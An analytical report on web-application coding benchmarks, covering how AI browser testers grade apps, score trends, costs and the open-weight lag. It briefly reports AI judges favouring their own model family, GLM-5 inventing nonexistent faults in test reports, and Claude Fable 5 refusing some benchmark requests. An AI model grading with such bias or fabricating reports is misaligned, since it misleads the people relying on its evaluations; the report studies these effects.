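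In *WebTestPilot*, Teoh, Lin and colleagues (2026) got much better results with GPT-4.1, an older model than Sonnet 4.5. They wrote 100 tests for four established open-source applications, including an online shop and an invoicing program. For each test, they planted one fault of a kind that users of these programs had reported, such as a missing button or a page showing the wrong data.

The WebTestPilot agent turns every expected result into an exact check written in code. When a test adds a product to a shopping cart, for example, the agent compares the cart's contents before and after to check that the earlier items are still there and that the total has risen by exactly the price of the new product. An agent that relies on a loose summary of earlier pages might check only that the product is in the cart.

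| Tester | Study | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, own checklist | Kong and colleagues | 32.1% | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, human checklist | Kong and colleagues | 61.0% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.1, human checklist | Kong and colleagues | 47.0% | 63.4% |
| PinATA, an earlier testing agent | Teoh and colleagues | 26% | 69% |
| WebTestPilot | Teoh and colleagues | 96% | 96% |

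PinATA completed only 8% of the tests as written, while WebTestPilot completed 99%. Many of PinATA's false alarms probably came from getting lost in the application, since a lost tester can wrongly conclude that a feature is missing. Teoh and colleagues also recreated 23 real faults from the programs' public records. WebTestPilot found 22 of them and PinATA found 15.

The planted faults were an easier test than most AI-built applications would be. The four programs had been in public use for more than five years, so almost everything except the planted fault worked, and the tests described every step. WebTestPilot also depended on clear instructions. In an experiment, it completed all the tests as originally worded but only 70% after a language model had shortened them or changed their style. Vals AI's line-by-line review of workflows therefore probably makes the evaluator's marks more reliable.

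### An older model testing newer ones

Sonnet 4.5 scored 22.6% on Vibe Code Bench as a builder, but by November 2026 it was grading the work of models that scored above 90%. It may still be a suitable tester, because a tester doesn't need to be able to write a login system to see whether one works. WebTestPilot's results with GPT-4.1 suggest that an older model can test well if it has the right software around it.

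More seriously, the agreement study covered only applications from early 2026, many of which had obvious faults. Better applications are likely to have faults that are harder to notice. They may also have more elements on each page, and Kong and colleagues found that AI testers generally did worse as that number grew. As real faults become rarer, the evaluator's own mistakes make up a larger share of the failures it reports.

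Version 1.1.1 has a newer evaluator and a second judge. Vals AI named neither model and published no new comparison with human testers, so the 86.4% figure applies to the older scores, including the 93.8% from 11 November, but not to the current ones.

In Kong and colleagues' experiment with the human checklist, Sonnet 4.5 missed roughly 236 faults and raised roughly 136 false alarms. The second judge reviews only failed checks, so it cannot correct missed faults, which would be the more common error if the new evaluator makes mistakes in similar proportions.

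### A Claude model marking Claude models

On 11 November 2026, Claude models held six of the top seven places on Vals AI's list, and a Claude model had graded the entries. Several studies have found that models favor their own work when they judge text. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions. On average, each placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did, and knowing who wrote the answers did not explain the effect. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), which tested how AI agents handle customer complaints, all four judges favored agents from their own model family, though GPT-5 did so the least.

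*Play Favorites* (2025) found that Claude and GPT judges also tended to give higher scores to other models in their family, after accounting for the quality of the text.

The evaluator in Vibe Code Bench has less room for favoritism than a judge of writing, because it has to report facts, such as whether a post appears in the feed. But strict criteria may not remove all the bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports that Pombal and colleagues found models favored their own family even when grading against a list of criteria. A browser tester could also favor its own family without preferring its style. For example, if Claude models tend to put a menu where another Claude model looks first, the evaluator will navigate their applications more easily.

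In the March 2026 paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came first even though Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the applications. This makes a very large bias towards Claude models unlikely, but a small one could still matter, since the best Gemini model was only 1.9 points behind the leading Claude model in November.

The evaluator's overall agreement with human testers is too coarse a measure to reveal a small bias in favor of applications built by Claude models. Only about a third of the substeps in the study came from those applications, so if the evaluator had wrongly passed an extra 5% of those substeps, overall agreement would have fallen by less than two points.

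Comparing the evaluator's marks for Claude models with its marks for others wouldn't show whether it favors Claude models either, because they may have built better applications. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) proposes comparing a judge's scores with trusted reference scores for the same work. Tran and colleagues already have the marks needed for this, from people who didn't know which model had built each application. If Sonnet 4.5 marked more substeps as passed than people did in Sonnet 4.6's applications, but not in those of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, that would be evidence of favoritism. Tran and colleagues' paper reports agreement only for all 18 applications together, and Vals AI has not published the figures for each builder.

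## How do other web application benchmarks set and judge the task?

An AI agent in a browser can test any application that a model builds, but it sometimes grades a feature incorrectly. Some other benchmarks instead use fixed test programs, which give consistent results but work only if the model uses names set in advance. Others use cheaper browser agents, lists of required features, combinations of measurements or public votes.

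### When the tests are the request

In *WebApp1K*, Cui (2024) dealt with the problem of names by showing the model the tests. The benchmark has 1,000 problems, 50 user actions in each of 20 kinds of application, such as blogs and job boards. GPT-4o wrote two short tests for each action, one in which the action succeeds and one in which the server reports an error. The model receives only these tests and an instruction to write code that passes them.

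In one problem, a reader comments on a blog post. The test types "Great post!" into a box labeled "Add a comment" and clicks "Submit". It then checks that the page sent exactly one request to the address /api/comments and now displays "Comment added successfully". The model can read the test, so it doesn't have to guess the labels, the address or the message.

However, a stand-in replaces the real server and returns a success or error code, and the test checks how the page reacts. GPT-4o's program for this problem, which Cui prints, passes both tests. It consists of a text box, a button and a message, and doesn't display a blog post or the reader's comment. Tests like these catch a broken button or a missing error message, but they don't check whether an application saves what a user enters.

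They are very cheap to run, so Cui gave each model ten attempts at every problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best pass@1, 88.1%, and GPT-4o was a point behind. Cui already considered the benchmark saturated by these two. Extra attempts hardly helped: Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88.6% of the problems at least once in ten attempts and failed the other 114 every time. This suggests that the cause is more likely something specific to those problems, such as an unusual requirement or a faulty test, than bad luck. The highest score in HyperAI's *Code Generation On Webapp1K React*, a table of published results, is 95.2% for OpenAI's o1-preview.

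### Twenty tasks in a row

Web-Bench, from the Chinese company ByteDance, also has 1,000 tasks, but they form 50 projects of 20 tasks each. The model builds each project one task at a time. For every task, it receives a description and the code so far, and its new code has to work with what it wrote earlier. Xu and colleagues estimate that a senior engineer would need four to eight hours for one project.

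Tasks have an average of 3.6 tests each, which operate the browser through Playwright. A model that fails a task sees the error messages and tries once more. If it fails again, the project ends and the remaining tasks count as failed. Pass@1 is stricter because it counts only the tasks the model passed before its first failed attempt.

This rule makes the scores look very low. Suppose a model has the same chance p of passing each task at the first attempt, regardless of how it did on the others. Its expected pass@1 is then

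(p + p² + p³ + … + p²⁰) / 20

The expected score is only 40% when p is 90%, and 61% when p is 95%. The best model at launch, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning, scored 25.1%, which corresponds to a p of about 84%. This conversion is rough because the real tasks get harder as a project goes on, but it shows that a model that scores 25% may be succeeding at most of the tasks it reaches.

Newer pass@1 scores are no higher. *WatchPoint* (Yang, Yang and Liu, September 2026) reported 25.0% for GLM-5 and 13.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much later model than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The conditions differed, though. Xu and colleagues used the best of five runs, while Yang and colleagues switched off extended reasoning and allowed 30 steps per task. With a second attempt at failed tasks, GLM-5 reached 44.5%, compared with 35.3% for the best model at launch. The equal pass@1 scores therefore don't show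 that models had stopped improving.

Fixed browser tests are good at finding small, specific faults. Yang and colleagues give the example of a page whose elements wrap onto new lines in the wrong direction, which a person glancing at the screen could easily miss. The tests are also quick. Yang and colleagues completed each run in two to four hours by working on ten projects at once, though a run skips every task that comes after a project's second failure in a row. Most of the effort comes earlier, when engineers write the projects and check that the tests are neither too strict nor too lenient.

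### Requirements with labels attached

*E2EDev* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is based on 46 popular web projects on GitHub, such as calculators and small games. It has 244 requirements in total describing what the projects do, and 703 tests for those requirements. Each test has a plain-English version, with a starting situation, a user action and an expected result, and a program that carries it out.

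The model receives very detailed requirements. One project is a piano played by clicking its keys. The request specifies each key's exact label in the code and the sound file it must play, and requires the key to stay highlighted for 150 milliseconds. Few people who can't program would write a request like this, but the labels allow the same test program to work on every model's piano.

The piano also shows how a fixed test can miss a fault completely. One step in the plain-English test requires the piano to play a sound, but the code for that step contains only Python's "pass" command, which does nothing, so a silent piano would satisfy it. Liu and colleagues confirmed that all their tests pass on the original projects. This rules out tests that are impossible to satisfy, but it doesn't detect empty tests, which also pass. Detecting those requires running the tests on a program with a known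 fault. Vals AI states that its reviewers checked both that Vibe Code Bench's tests pass when a feature works and that they fail when it is broken or missing.

Writing the tests took about three and a half hours per project, even with GPT-4o producing the first drafts. People had to correct nearly half of the drafted test cases, mostly because the cases were too vague to turn into a program. To keep testing simple, Liu and colleagues left out projects that needed a lot of setup, such as configuring a database, so the benchmark tests little of an application's server side.

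The best result came from Claude Haiku 4.5 in GPT-Engineer, an open-source harness. Its programs passed 69.4% of the tests but fully satisfied only 53.8% of the requirements, because a requirement counts only if all of its tests pass. Liu and colleagues also report a "balanced score" of 60.0% for the same programs, and their figures fit a weighting of 60% for requirements and 40% for tests.

The harness made an even larger difference. GPT-4o satisfied 46.0% of the requirements when given a plain prompt and 50.8% when run in GPT-Engineer. In MetaGPT, which divides the work among several AI agents with roles such as product manager and programmer, it satisfied none. The product manager agent often rewrote or shortened the requirements before they reached the programmer agent, which often did not follow the planned file structure.

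### A browser agent and 647 checks

Browser agents don't need agreed labels, but Liang, Wan and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Runnable Code to Shippable Applications* that ready-made agents are expensive and often imprecise or wrong.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) accepted these drawbacks in *WebGen-Bench*, which came out six months before Vibe Code Bench. Their benchmark has 101 requests, each about a paragraph long. One is for a site where people present their skills and search for others by qualification. It specifies a cream-colored background and brown buttons. Lu and colleagues removed technical details so that the requests would resemble those of people who can't program.

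The requests come with 647 checks, each consisting of an action and an expected result. An agent called WebVoyager, running on a fairly small open model, carries them out and answers "yes", "partial" or "no". The score gives half credit for partial success:

accuracy = (yes + ½ × partial) / all checks

DeepSeek-R1 had the highest score at launch, 27.8%, using Bolt.diy, an open-source harness for building websites. The model fully passed 24.7% of the checks and partly passed 6.2%.

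Some of the checks concern colors and layout, and models passed these much more often than checks of whether features worked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 52.0% on the design checks and 17.1% on the feature checks, so a site can earn about half of the points for appearance even if few of its features work.

To test the agent's reliability, Lu and colleagues had people repeat its checks for three models. At least three people judged every case, and a fourth settled disagreements. The agent agreed with them on 86.1% to 94.4% of cases, although an agent that always answered "no" would have agreed on 58% to 70%. The totals are more reassuring, because the accuracy the agent reported for each model was within 2.3 points of the human figure. Its wrong passes and wrong failures therefore mostly canceled out.

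Lu and colleagues estimate that testing one model by hand takes almost 11 hours and costs about $378, assuming one minute per check. Using the agent avoids most of that expense, but *WebCraftBench* (2026) points out that a failed check may be the agent's fault and not the application's.

While developing a system that gives a programming model feedback on its failed tests, Yang and colleagues found GLM-5 reporting faults that didn't exist. In an early version, a script recorded what the browser displayed and GLM-5 interpreted the record. On a calculator project, GLM-5 invented a page titled "Blog" and several server errors. The programming model acted on such reports and passed only 4 of the project's 20 tasks, down from 11. The problem went away when Yang and colleagues gave the programming model the raw measurements instead.

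### What 600 examples did to a score

Lu and colleagues also measured how far training on similar tasks can raise a score. Their project descriptions had produced many more requests than the test needed, so they removed those that closely resembled a test request and kept the remaining 6,667 for training. They had DeepSeek-V3 build websites for about 2,000 of these and kept the records for the 600 websites whose appearance GPT-4o graded at least 3 out of 5.

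Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 9.5% before training on these records and 38.2% afterwards.

| Training examples | Accuracy on WebGen-Bench |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% |
| 150 | 25.1% |
| 300 | 31.9% |
| 600 | 38.2% |

The trained 32B model did better than DeepSeek-R1, the best of the untrained models, and far better than DeepSeek-V3, which produced its training examples and scored 20.8%. Even a version with 7 billion parameters reached 28.4%. Training raised the 32B model's score on checks of working features from 1.9% to 29.1%, so better colors don't explain the gain.

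Lu and colleagues found none of the test requests in the training data. But the training requests came from the same people and process as the test requests, and the model was trained in the same harness used for the test. Some of the improvement may come from learning how Bolt.diy works and what kind of site the checks reward. More than half of the total improvement came from the first 150 examples, which fits this explanation, since a model can pick up conventions from a few examples more easily than it can learn to program. Holding out the test set does not prevent this kind of training, because anyone who knows roughly what the tasks look like can write more of them.

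Later scores on WebGen-Bench are much higher. *WebGen-Agent* (2025) kept the same judge but used a new harness that gives the model feedback from screenshots and from an agent that tries out the site. Three of the models from the original study did significantly better with it than with Bolt.diy. By January 2026, Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, listed a system called InfiniteWeb at 85.6%, ahead of OpenAI's Codex at 81.2% and Anthropic's Claude Code at 74.3%. Bolt.diy was at 67.0%, more than twice the best score at launch. The harness has the same name in both cases, so most of that increase probably comes from better models, unless the judge also changed.

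Published WebGen-Bench results don't all use the same measure. *WebGen-R1* (2026) reports the percentage of websites that pass a set of interactive checks and, separately, the percentage that load without errors. The loading percentage is not comparable with Lu and colleagues' accuracy, even though both cover the same 101 requests.

### Requests from Replit's customers

Replit, which sells a tool for building applications from plain-English requests, made *ViBench* with the investment firm Georgian and a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University. The 15 applications in the first version came from Replit's production records. In *Vibe Check*, Vaezipoor, who works at Georgian, writes that people who build software now include hobbyists, product managers and company founders. Like Vibe Code Bench, *ViBench* uses a browser agent to test the applications that the AI builds. Replit has since followed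 it with ViBench 2.0.

Replit's use of real requests is an advantage, since Vals AI and Lu and colleagues had to imagine what people without programming skills would want. But Replit also competes with companies whose tools the benchmark can measure, and it has spent years adapting its product to the customers who make these requests. The choice of tasks could therefore favor Replit's tool, even if everyone who worked on the benchmark was careful to be fair.

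With only 15 applications, average scores also depend a lot on chance. On Vibe Code Bench, GPT-5.3-Codex's scores on individual applications had a standard deviation of about 33 points. If results on *ViBench* vary as much, an average over 15 applications has a standard error of 33/√15, or about 8.5 points, nearly twice the error for 50 applications. A ranking of two tools would then mean little unless their scores differed by a wide margin.

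### Six applications and a rubric

This problem is worse for AfterQuery's *App-Bench*, which has only six tasks. The tasks are demanding and come from fields such as healthcare, finance and legal services. The applications need user accounts, a database, payments through Stripe, emails, and updates that appear on several users' screens at once. Some must include an AI assistant that can search documents and the web. The tool being tested receives one prompt, and nobody edits the result.

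AfterQuery judges the applications with a rubric, a list of required features. A rubric suits features that are hard to test with a fixed series of clicks, such as an AI assistant that must use the right document. It also gives credit for partial success. But two graders can disagree about whether a feature is good enough, so the result depends on how precisely the rubric describes it. Grading also takes more effort per application, which may be partly why the benchmark has only six applications.

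AfterQuery lists results for ten products, each with its own harness:

| Product | Score |
|---|---|
| Orchids | 76.8% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.5 | 67.5% |
| v0 | 64.9% |
| Bolt | 53.6% |
| Google AI Studio with Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 50.3% |
| Codex with GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 38.4% |
| Replit | 35.1% |
| Cursor with Composer 1 | 27.8% |
| Lovable | 25.8% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% |

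This is more useful to someone choosing a product than a list of models tested in a harness that isn't sold as a product, but it is less useful for comparing models. Google appears twice, at 50.3% and 0.0%, but the two entries differ in both the tool and the model, so the table can't show which caused the gap. Under the same assumption about variation as before, the standard error for six applications would be more than 13 points, so Orchids' nine-point lead over Claude Code could easily disappear with six other tasks.

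AfterQuery sells training data to AI developers and says its sales have passed $100 million a year on an annualized basis. A benchmark on which well-known products fail is good advertising for data that could help them improve. Vals AI sells evaluations and benefits when AI companies care about its rankings. Both companies therefore gain from a test that looks important and still leaves room for improvement, which could affect how strict they make the pass rule. Neither has an obvious reason to favor one developer over another.

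### Twenty-four measurements in one number

*WebCoderBench* (2026) has by far the largest collection of real requests, with 1,572 requirements from users. They vary in style and some include material other than text. The benchmark combines 24 measurements in nine groups. Fixed rules produce some of them, and a language model judges the others. The overall score is a weighted sum,

score = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w₂₄m₂₄

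where each m is a measurement and each w is its weight. The weights come from human preferences, so that qualities people care about more have a greater influence on the total.

This approach makes it practical to test thousands of applications without a browser agent, and it shows where each model is strong or weak. None of the 12 models and two agents in the original comparison did best on all 24 measurements, which naming a single winner would have hidden.

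The total can be hard to interpret, though. Suppose working features had a weight of 50%, appearance 30% and code quality 20%. A site with 40 points for features and 90 for each of the other two would score 65, and so would a site with 70 for features and 60 for each of the others. A customer trying to sell something would much prefer the second site.

*WebCraftBench* raises the more basic objection that *WebCoderBench* examines the code and the page as it first appears, but nobody clicks through the application. A judge that reads the code might give credit for a complete checkout page even if users can't reach it because no button leads there.

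### Letting the public vote

WebDev Arena, which the team behind Chatbot Arena opened in December 2024, has no fixed tasks at all. A visitor types a request for a website, two unnamed models each build one, and the visitor tries both and picks a favorite. The site then reveals the names and uses the votes to calculate a rating for each model. In the usual system of this kind, model A's expected chance of beating model B is

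P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the ratings. A model with 100 points more than its opponent should win about 64% of the votes, and one with 400 more should win about 91%.

Voting picks up things that the other methods largely miss, such as whether a page is pleasant to use or suits the visitor's purpose. New visitors keep bringing new requests, so nobody can memorize the test. The ratings also have no maximum, because people can still prefer one model to another however good the models get.

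For the same reason, a rating doesn't show whether the sites work. If both are broken, the less broken one can still win, and its rating goes up as a flawless site's would. Visitors also see the design immediately but are unlikely to create two accounts and check whether one receives a notification from the other. In Lu and colleagues' study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet built the best-looking sites, with an average grade of 3.0 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for DeepSeek-R1. But when people tested the features and design requirements one by one, DeepSeek-R1 scored higher, 30.1% to 26.0%, whereas a quick vote could have put Claude ahead.

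### Why 40% on one benchmark is not 40% on another

Each of the percentages above is a share of something different.

| Benchmark | What the model receives | What the main score counts | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebApp1K | Two tests | Problems solved in one attempt | 88.1% at launch, later 95.2% |
| Web-Bench | 20 tasks, one after another | Tasks passed before the first failure | 25.1% at launch, 25.0% in September 2026 |
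| E2EDev | Detailed requirements with labels | Requirements that pass all their tests | 53.8% |
| WebGen-Bench | A paragraph | Checks passed, with half credit for partial success | 27.8% at launch, 85.6% in January 2026 |
| App-Bench | One prompt | Credit on a rubric | 76.8% |

A model that can build 19 of an application's 20 features but always fails on the ninth would score 40% on Web-Bench. It would pass eight tasks, fail the ninth twice and not get to attempt the other eleven. If WebGen-Bench had one check for each feature, the same model would score 95% there, and a score of 40% would mean that most of the features were missing or broken.

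Scores also depend on how much the request tells the model. WebApp1K shows it the exact message that the page must display, while on Vibe Code Bench it has to infer from a page of ordinary English that a user who types too much should get a warning. Models can also do better when they are able to test their own work. Liang and colleagues gave programming agents a system that derives tests from the request, tries them in a browser and reports the failures. With sufficiently capable models, this raised accuracy by 15.5 to 23.7 percentage points. Two benchmarks with the same requests and grading could therefore produce very different scores if only one let the model use such a system.

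Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 51.5% on Vibe Code Bench and 13.4% on Web-Bench, but the two benchmarks tested it under different conditions and graded it by different rules. On Vibe Code Bench, the model had up to five hours for each application and could fail on one feature and still earn credit for later ones. On Web-Bench, it had 30 steps for each task and no extended reasoning, and two failures in a row ended the project. The gap in scores alone therefore does not show that Web-Bench contains much harder programming. Comparing the difficulty of the tasks would require running the same model in the same harness on both benchmarks and grading the results by the same rule.

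## How fast have scores risen?

In the year from November 2025, the top score on Vibe Code Bench rose from 24.6% to 93.8%. About 95% of that rise had happened by 9 June 2026. The size of the early jump is uncertain because Vals AI changed the benchmark partway through. Whether progress slowed afterwards depends partly on the measure used. The cost of building an application that passes a given share of the tests also fell steeply.

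### The record-holders

The table lists every model that set a record on version 1.1, with its release date.

| Model | Release | Score on version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 20.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 24.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 53.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 67.4% |
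| Claude Opus 4.7 | mid-April 2026 | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | around 1 June 2026 | 82.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September or October 2026 | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | early November 2026 | 93.8% |

Only one later model came close to Fable 5.2's 93.77% before Vals AI moved to version 1.1.1 on 23 November. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 93.70%, according to Vals AI's running log of results, *Independent Evaluation, Unbiased Benchmarks*. Grading is stricter in version 1.1.1, so the two models' scores on it, 83.5% and 80.2%, don't belong in the same series.

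Fable 5's record stood for about three months. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and it scored 90.3%, a tenth of a point below Fable 5. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 90.3%.

Some of these scores come from more than one model. According to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), Opus 4.8 handled the requests that Fable 5 refused, though this mainly affected other benchmarks. Opus 5.5's score was affected more, because older Claude models took over on four of the 50 applications. If those four counted as failures, its score would be 83.3%.

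Other models' scores rose too. Meta's Muse Spark scored 19.7% in the spring of 2026, and its successor, Muse Spark 1.1, scored 72.2% that summer. Grok 4.3 scored 19.4%, and Grok 4.5 scored 69.0%. On Vals AI's list of 3 December, 38 of the 53 models scored above 61.8%, the best result in the March paper, even though the rule for passing a workflow had become stricter. The list consists mostly of recent models, so it provides little evidence of how many older ones remain in use.

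### A jump across two versions

The largest step in the table, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, is probably too large. Vals AI says it reran every model for version 1.1 in February 2026, but the oldest scores look like copies of the version 1.0 results.

GPT-5.1 scores 24.61% on version 1.1, according to Vals AI's *GPT 5.1* (2025). The record on version 1.0 was also 24.6% when GPT-5.2 came out in December. The version 1.1 list also shows the same average costs per application for Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, to the cent, as Krishnan gave at launch. Two separate runs of 50 applications would almost never cost exactly the same, so the matching costs probably come from the same runs.

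The models that Vals AI clearly did run again scored much higher on the new version:

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.3% in December, 46.9% in February | 53.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 41.4% | 61.8% |

The two models also switched places. Vals AI had suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex did worse on version 1.0 because it was less suited to the OpenHands harness. It was eight points ahead a few weeks later, in a revised version of the same harness.

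Vals AI's *GPT 5.2* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 raised the record on version 1.0 by 16.7 points. The table above shows a rise of 28.9 points, but the other 12.2 appeared only after the new version and the new run. If GPT-5.1 had gained as much from the change as the two models above, it would have scored between 31% and 45% on version 1.1. GPT-5.2 was still a big improvement, but its 53.5% is a safer starting point for measuring how fast scores rise than GPT-5.1's 24.6%.

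Vals AI's own records show that at least four models had passed 20% by December 2025. These are the first three in the table of record-holders and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which scored 22.2% in Vals AI's *GPT 5.1 Codex Max* (2025). But when Vals AI announced Fable 5 in June 2026, it stated that no model had passed 20% six months earlier, which makes the rise look even larger.

### Three ways to measure the pace

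The simplest measure is the number of points gained per month. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 61.8%, and Fable 5.2 scored 93.8% about nine months later, so the rate was

(93.8 − 61.8) / 9 ≈ 3.6 points per month

The failure rate, which is 100% minus the score, is a second measure of progress. It fell from 38.2% to 6.2% in nine months, a factor of about six. That is about 2.6 halvings (log₂(38.2/6.2)), or one every 3.4 months.

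The third measure uses log-odds. If p is the score as a fraction, its log-odds are

L = ln(p / (1 − p))

The fraction inside the brackets is the number of passes per failure, which was about a third for GPT-5.1, 1.6 for GPT-5.3-Codex and about 15 for Fable 5.2. Their log-odds are −1.12, 0.48 and 2.71. A score of 50% has log-odds of zero, and log-odds have no upper limit. Between GPT-5.3-Codex and Fable 5.2, log-odds rose by 2.23, an average of 0.25 per month.

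| Period | Points per month | Time to halve failures | Log-odds per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.3-Codex (2.8 months) | 13.5 | 2.8 months | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.3-Codex (1.8 months) | 4.5 | 6.5 months | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex to Fable 5.2 (9 months) | 3.6 | 3.4 months | 0.25 |

Measured from GPT-5.1, progress slowed after February on all three measures. Points per month fell by almost three quarters and log-odds per month by more than half, while failures took only slightly longer to halve. Starting from GPT-5.2 instead avoids mixing versions. In that comparison, points per month fell slightly, but progress sped up on the other two measures. The early rate there is very uncertain, because the two models were only 8.3 points apart and the random error in that difference is about seven points.

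The measures disagree because a point means something different at each level. For a small change in log-odds, the change in the score is

Δp ≈ p(1 − p) × ΔL

An increase of 0.1 in log-odds adds 2.5 points at a score of 50%, 0.9 points at 90% and 0.6 points at 93.8%. If models improved at a constant rate in log-odds, their scores would rise by fewer and fewer points as they approached 100%.

The failure rate has the opposite weakness. A model that goes from 1% to 10% passes ten times as many tests, but its failure rate only falls from 99% to 90%. When scores are near 100%, the failure rate and log-odds give similar results, because the pass rate has little room to grow and any change in the odds comes mostly from the failures.

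Each measure suits a different purpose. A gain in points shows how many more features work in an average application. The failure rate may matter more to someone who uses the finished application every day, because it shows how often something is broken. Log-odds are better for comparing progress at the bottom of the scale with progress at the top.

On all three measures, the leading score rose more slowly after June 2026:

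| Period | Points per month | Time to halve failures | Log-odds per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 to Fable 5 (6 months) | 6.2 | 2.6 months | 0.35 |
| Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 (5 months) | 0.7 | 8 months | 0.09 |

This slowdown is less certain than it looks, because Fable 5's score had a standard error of 2.1 points. Its log-odds would be 2.02 at one standard error below that score and 2.51 at one standard error above, a range as wide as the gain from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2.

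Faulty tests could also hide progress among the best models, because they can account for most of the few failures those models have. In November, Vals AI found some test steps that were impossible or ambiguous. Suppose, for illustration, that 4% of the workflows were impossible to pass. With those workflows excluded, Fable 5 would have log-odds of 2.77 and Fable 5.2 would have 3.74. That gain of 0.97 is about twice the 0.47 implied by the published scores. The same correction would raise GPT-5.3-Codex, which fails far more often, only from 0.48 to 0.59.

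### Why a straight line overshoots

Extending past scores in a straight line can give forecasts above 100%, the maximum score. A line drawn in February 2026 through the scores of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex would have reached 102% in November. A line drawn in June from GPT-5.2 to Fable 5 would have reached about 121%.

The mistake is easy to make because a plot of scores can look straight for a long time. Between scores of 20% and 80%, the factor p(1 − p) stays between 0.16 and 0.25, so steady progress in log-odds raises the score at a nearly steady rate. Above 80%, the factor drops quickly and the curve flattens.

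Extending the trend in log-odds keeps forecasts between 0% and 100%. Based on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex, this method would have predicted 89% for November, fairly close to the actual 93.8%. But starting from GPT-5.1 instead of GPT-5.2 would have given 99.7%, which means one workflow in 300 would fail, when about one in 16 actually did. The method still needs a reliable starting point, and models may not keep improving at the same rate.

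### The price of a working application

The cost of building an application is the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, that a model reads and writes, multiplied by the price per token.

| Model | Release | Score on version 1.1 | Cost per application | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 53.5% | $17.75 | 83 minutes |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 61.8% | $11.91 | 76 minutes |
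| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 90.4% | $41.71 | 62 minutes |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | September or October 2026 | 90.4% | $6.07 | 35 minutes |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | October 2026 | 87.7% | $0.58 | 16 minutes |
| Muse Ember | by early November 2026 | 83.7% | $0.05 | 3 minutes |

Muse Ember, a small model from Meta, scored 22 points more than GPT-5.3-Codex at less than 1/200 of the cost. This is equivalent to the price halving about every five weeks for nine months. That rate is based on two models from different companies, so it would be rash to project it forward. The price of reaching a higher score, 90.4%, fell from $41.71 to $6.07 within about four months.

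The top-scoring model, Fable 5.2, however, cost $22.13 per application, almost twice as much as GPT-5.3-Codex had cost when it led. Gemini 4 Neon scored within a tenth of a point of Fable 5.2 for $6.76 per application.

Cheaper tokens explain part of the fall. Muse Ember costs $0.10 per million input tokens and used an average of 5.4 million tokens per application. Those tokens would cost $0.54 at that price, so most of them must have been billed at a much lower rate. Companies usually charge less for text that a model has already processed, and an agent rereads its earlier work at almost every step.

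Some models also need fewer tokens than their predecessors. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, charges two to four times as much per token for V4.1 Flash as for its predecessor, but V4.1 Flash costs less on most of Vals AI's agent benchmarks because it uses fewer tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives prices 20% below those of Fable 5.1. The new model also used 40% fewer tokens per application, and the cost of an application fell by a third.

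The table compares list prices, which companies can set below their own costs to attract customers. Prices for similar quality can also differ widely at any one time. On its release, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 0.2 points less than Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but cost $0.41 per application, compared with $17.59 for Kimi K3. A customer could have saved far more by switching models that day than by waiting several months for the price of Kimi K3 to fall.

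### The open-weight lag

Kimi K3 and the DeepSeek models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them on their own computers. The leaders on Vibe Code Bench have all been closed models, available only through their developers or partners. One way to measure the gap between the two groups is by how long open-weight models took to match a closed model's earlier score.

| Closed model and score | Open-weight model that passed it | Delay |
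|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, 61.8% | GLM-5.2, 64.0% | about 4 months |
| Claude Opus 4.7, 71.0% | Kimi K3, 84.9% | about 3 months |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 82.7% | Kimi K3, 84.9% | less than 2 months |
| Claude Fable 5, 90.4% | none by 11 November 2026 | more than 5 months |

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI models, dates GLM-5.2 to 16 June 2026. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Kimi K3 was out by 22 July, when a White House adviser commented on its origins.

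The delay shrank and then grew again, mainly because closed models improved in jumps. Kimi K3 passed Opus 4.8 within two months but never reached Fable 5, although those two closed models came out only about a week apart. By autumn, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 had come within 2.7 points of Fable 5 on version 1.1, and within 0.7 points under the stricter grading of version 1.1.1.

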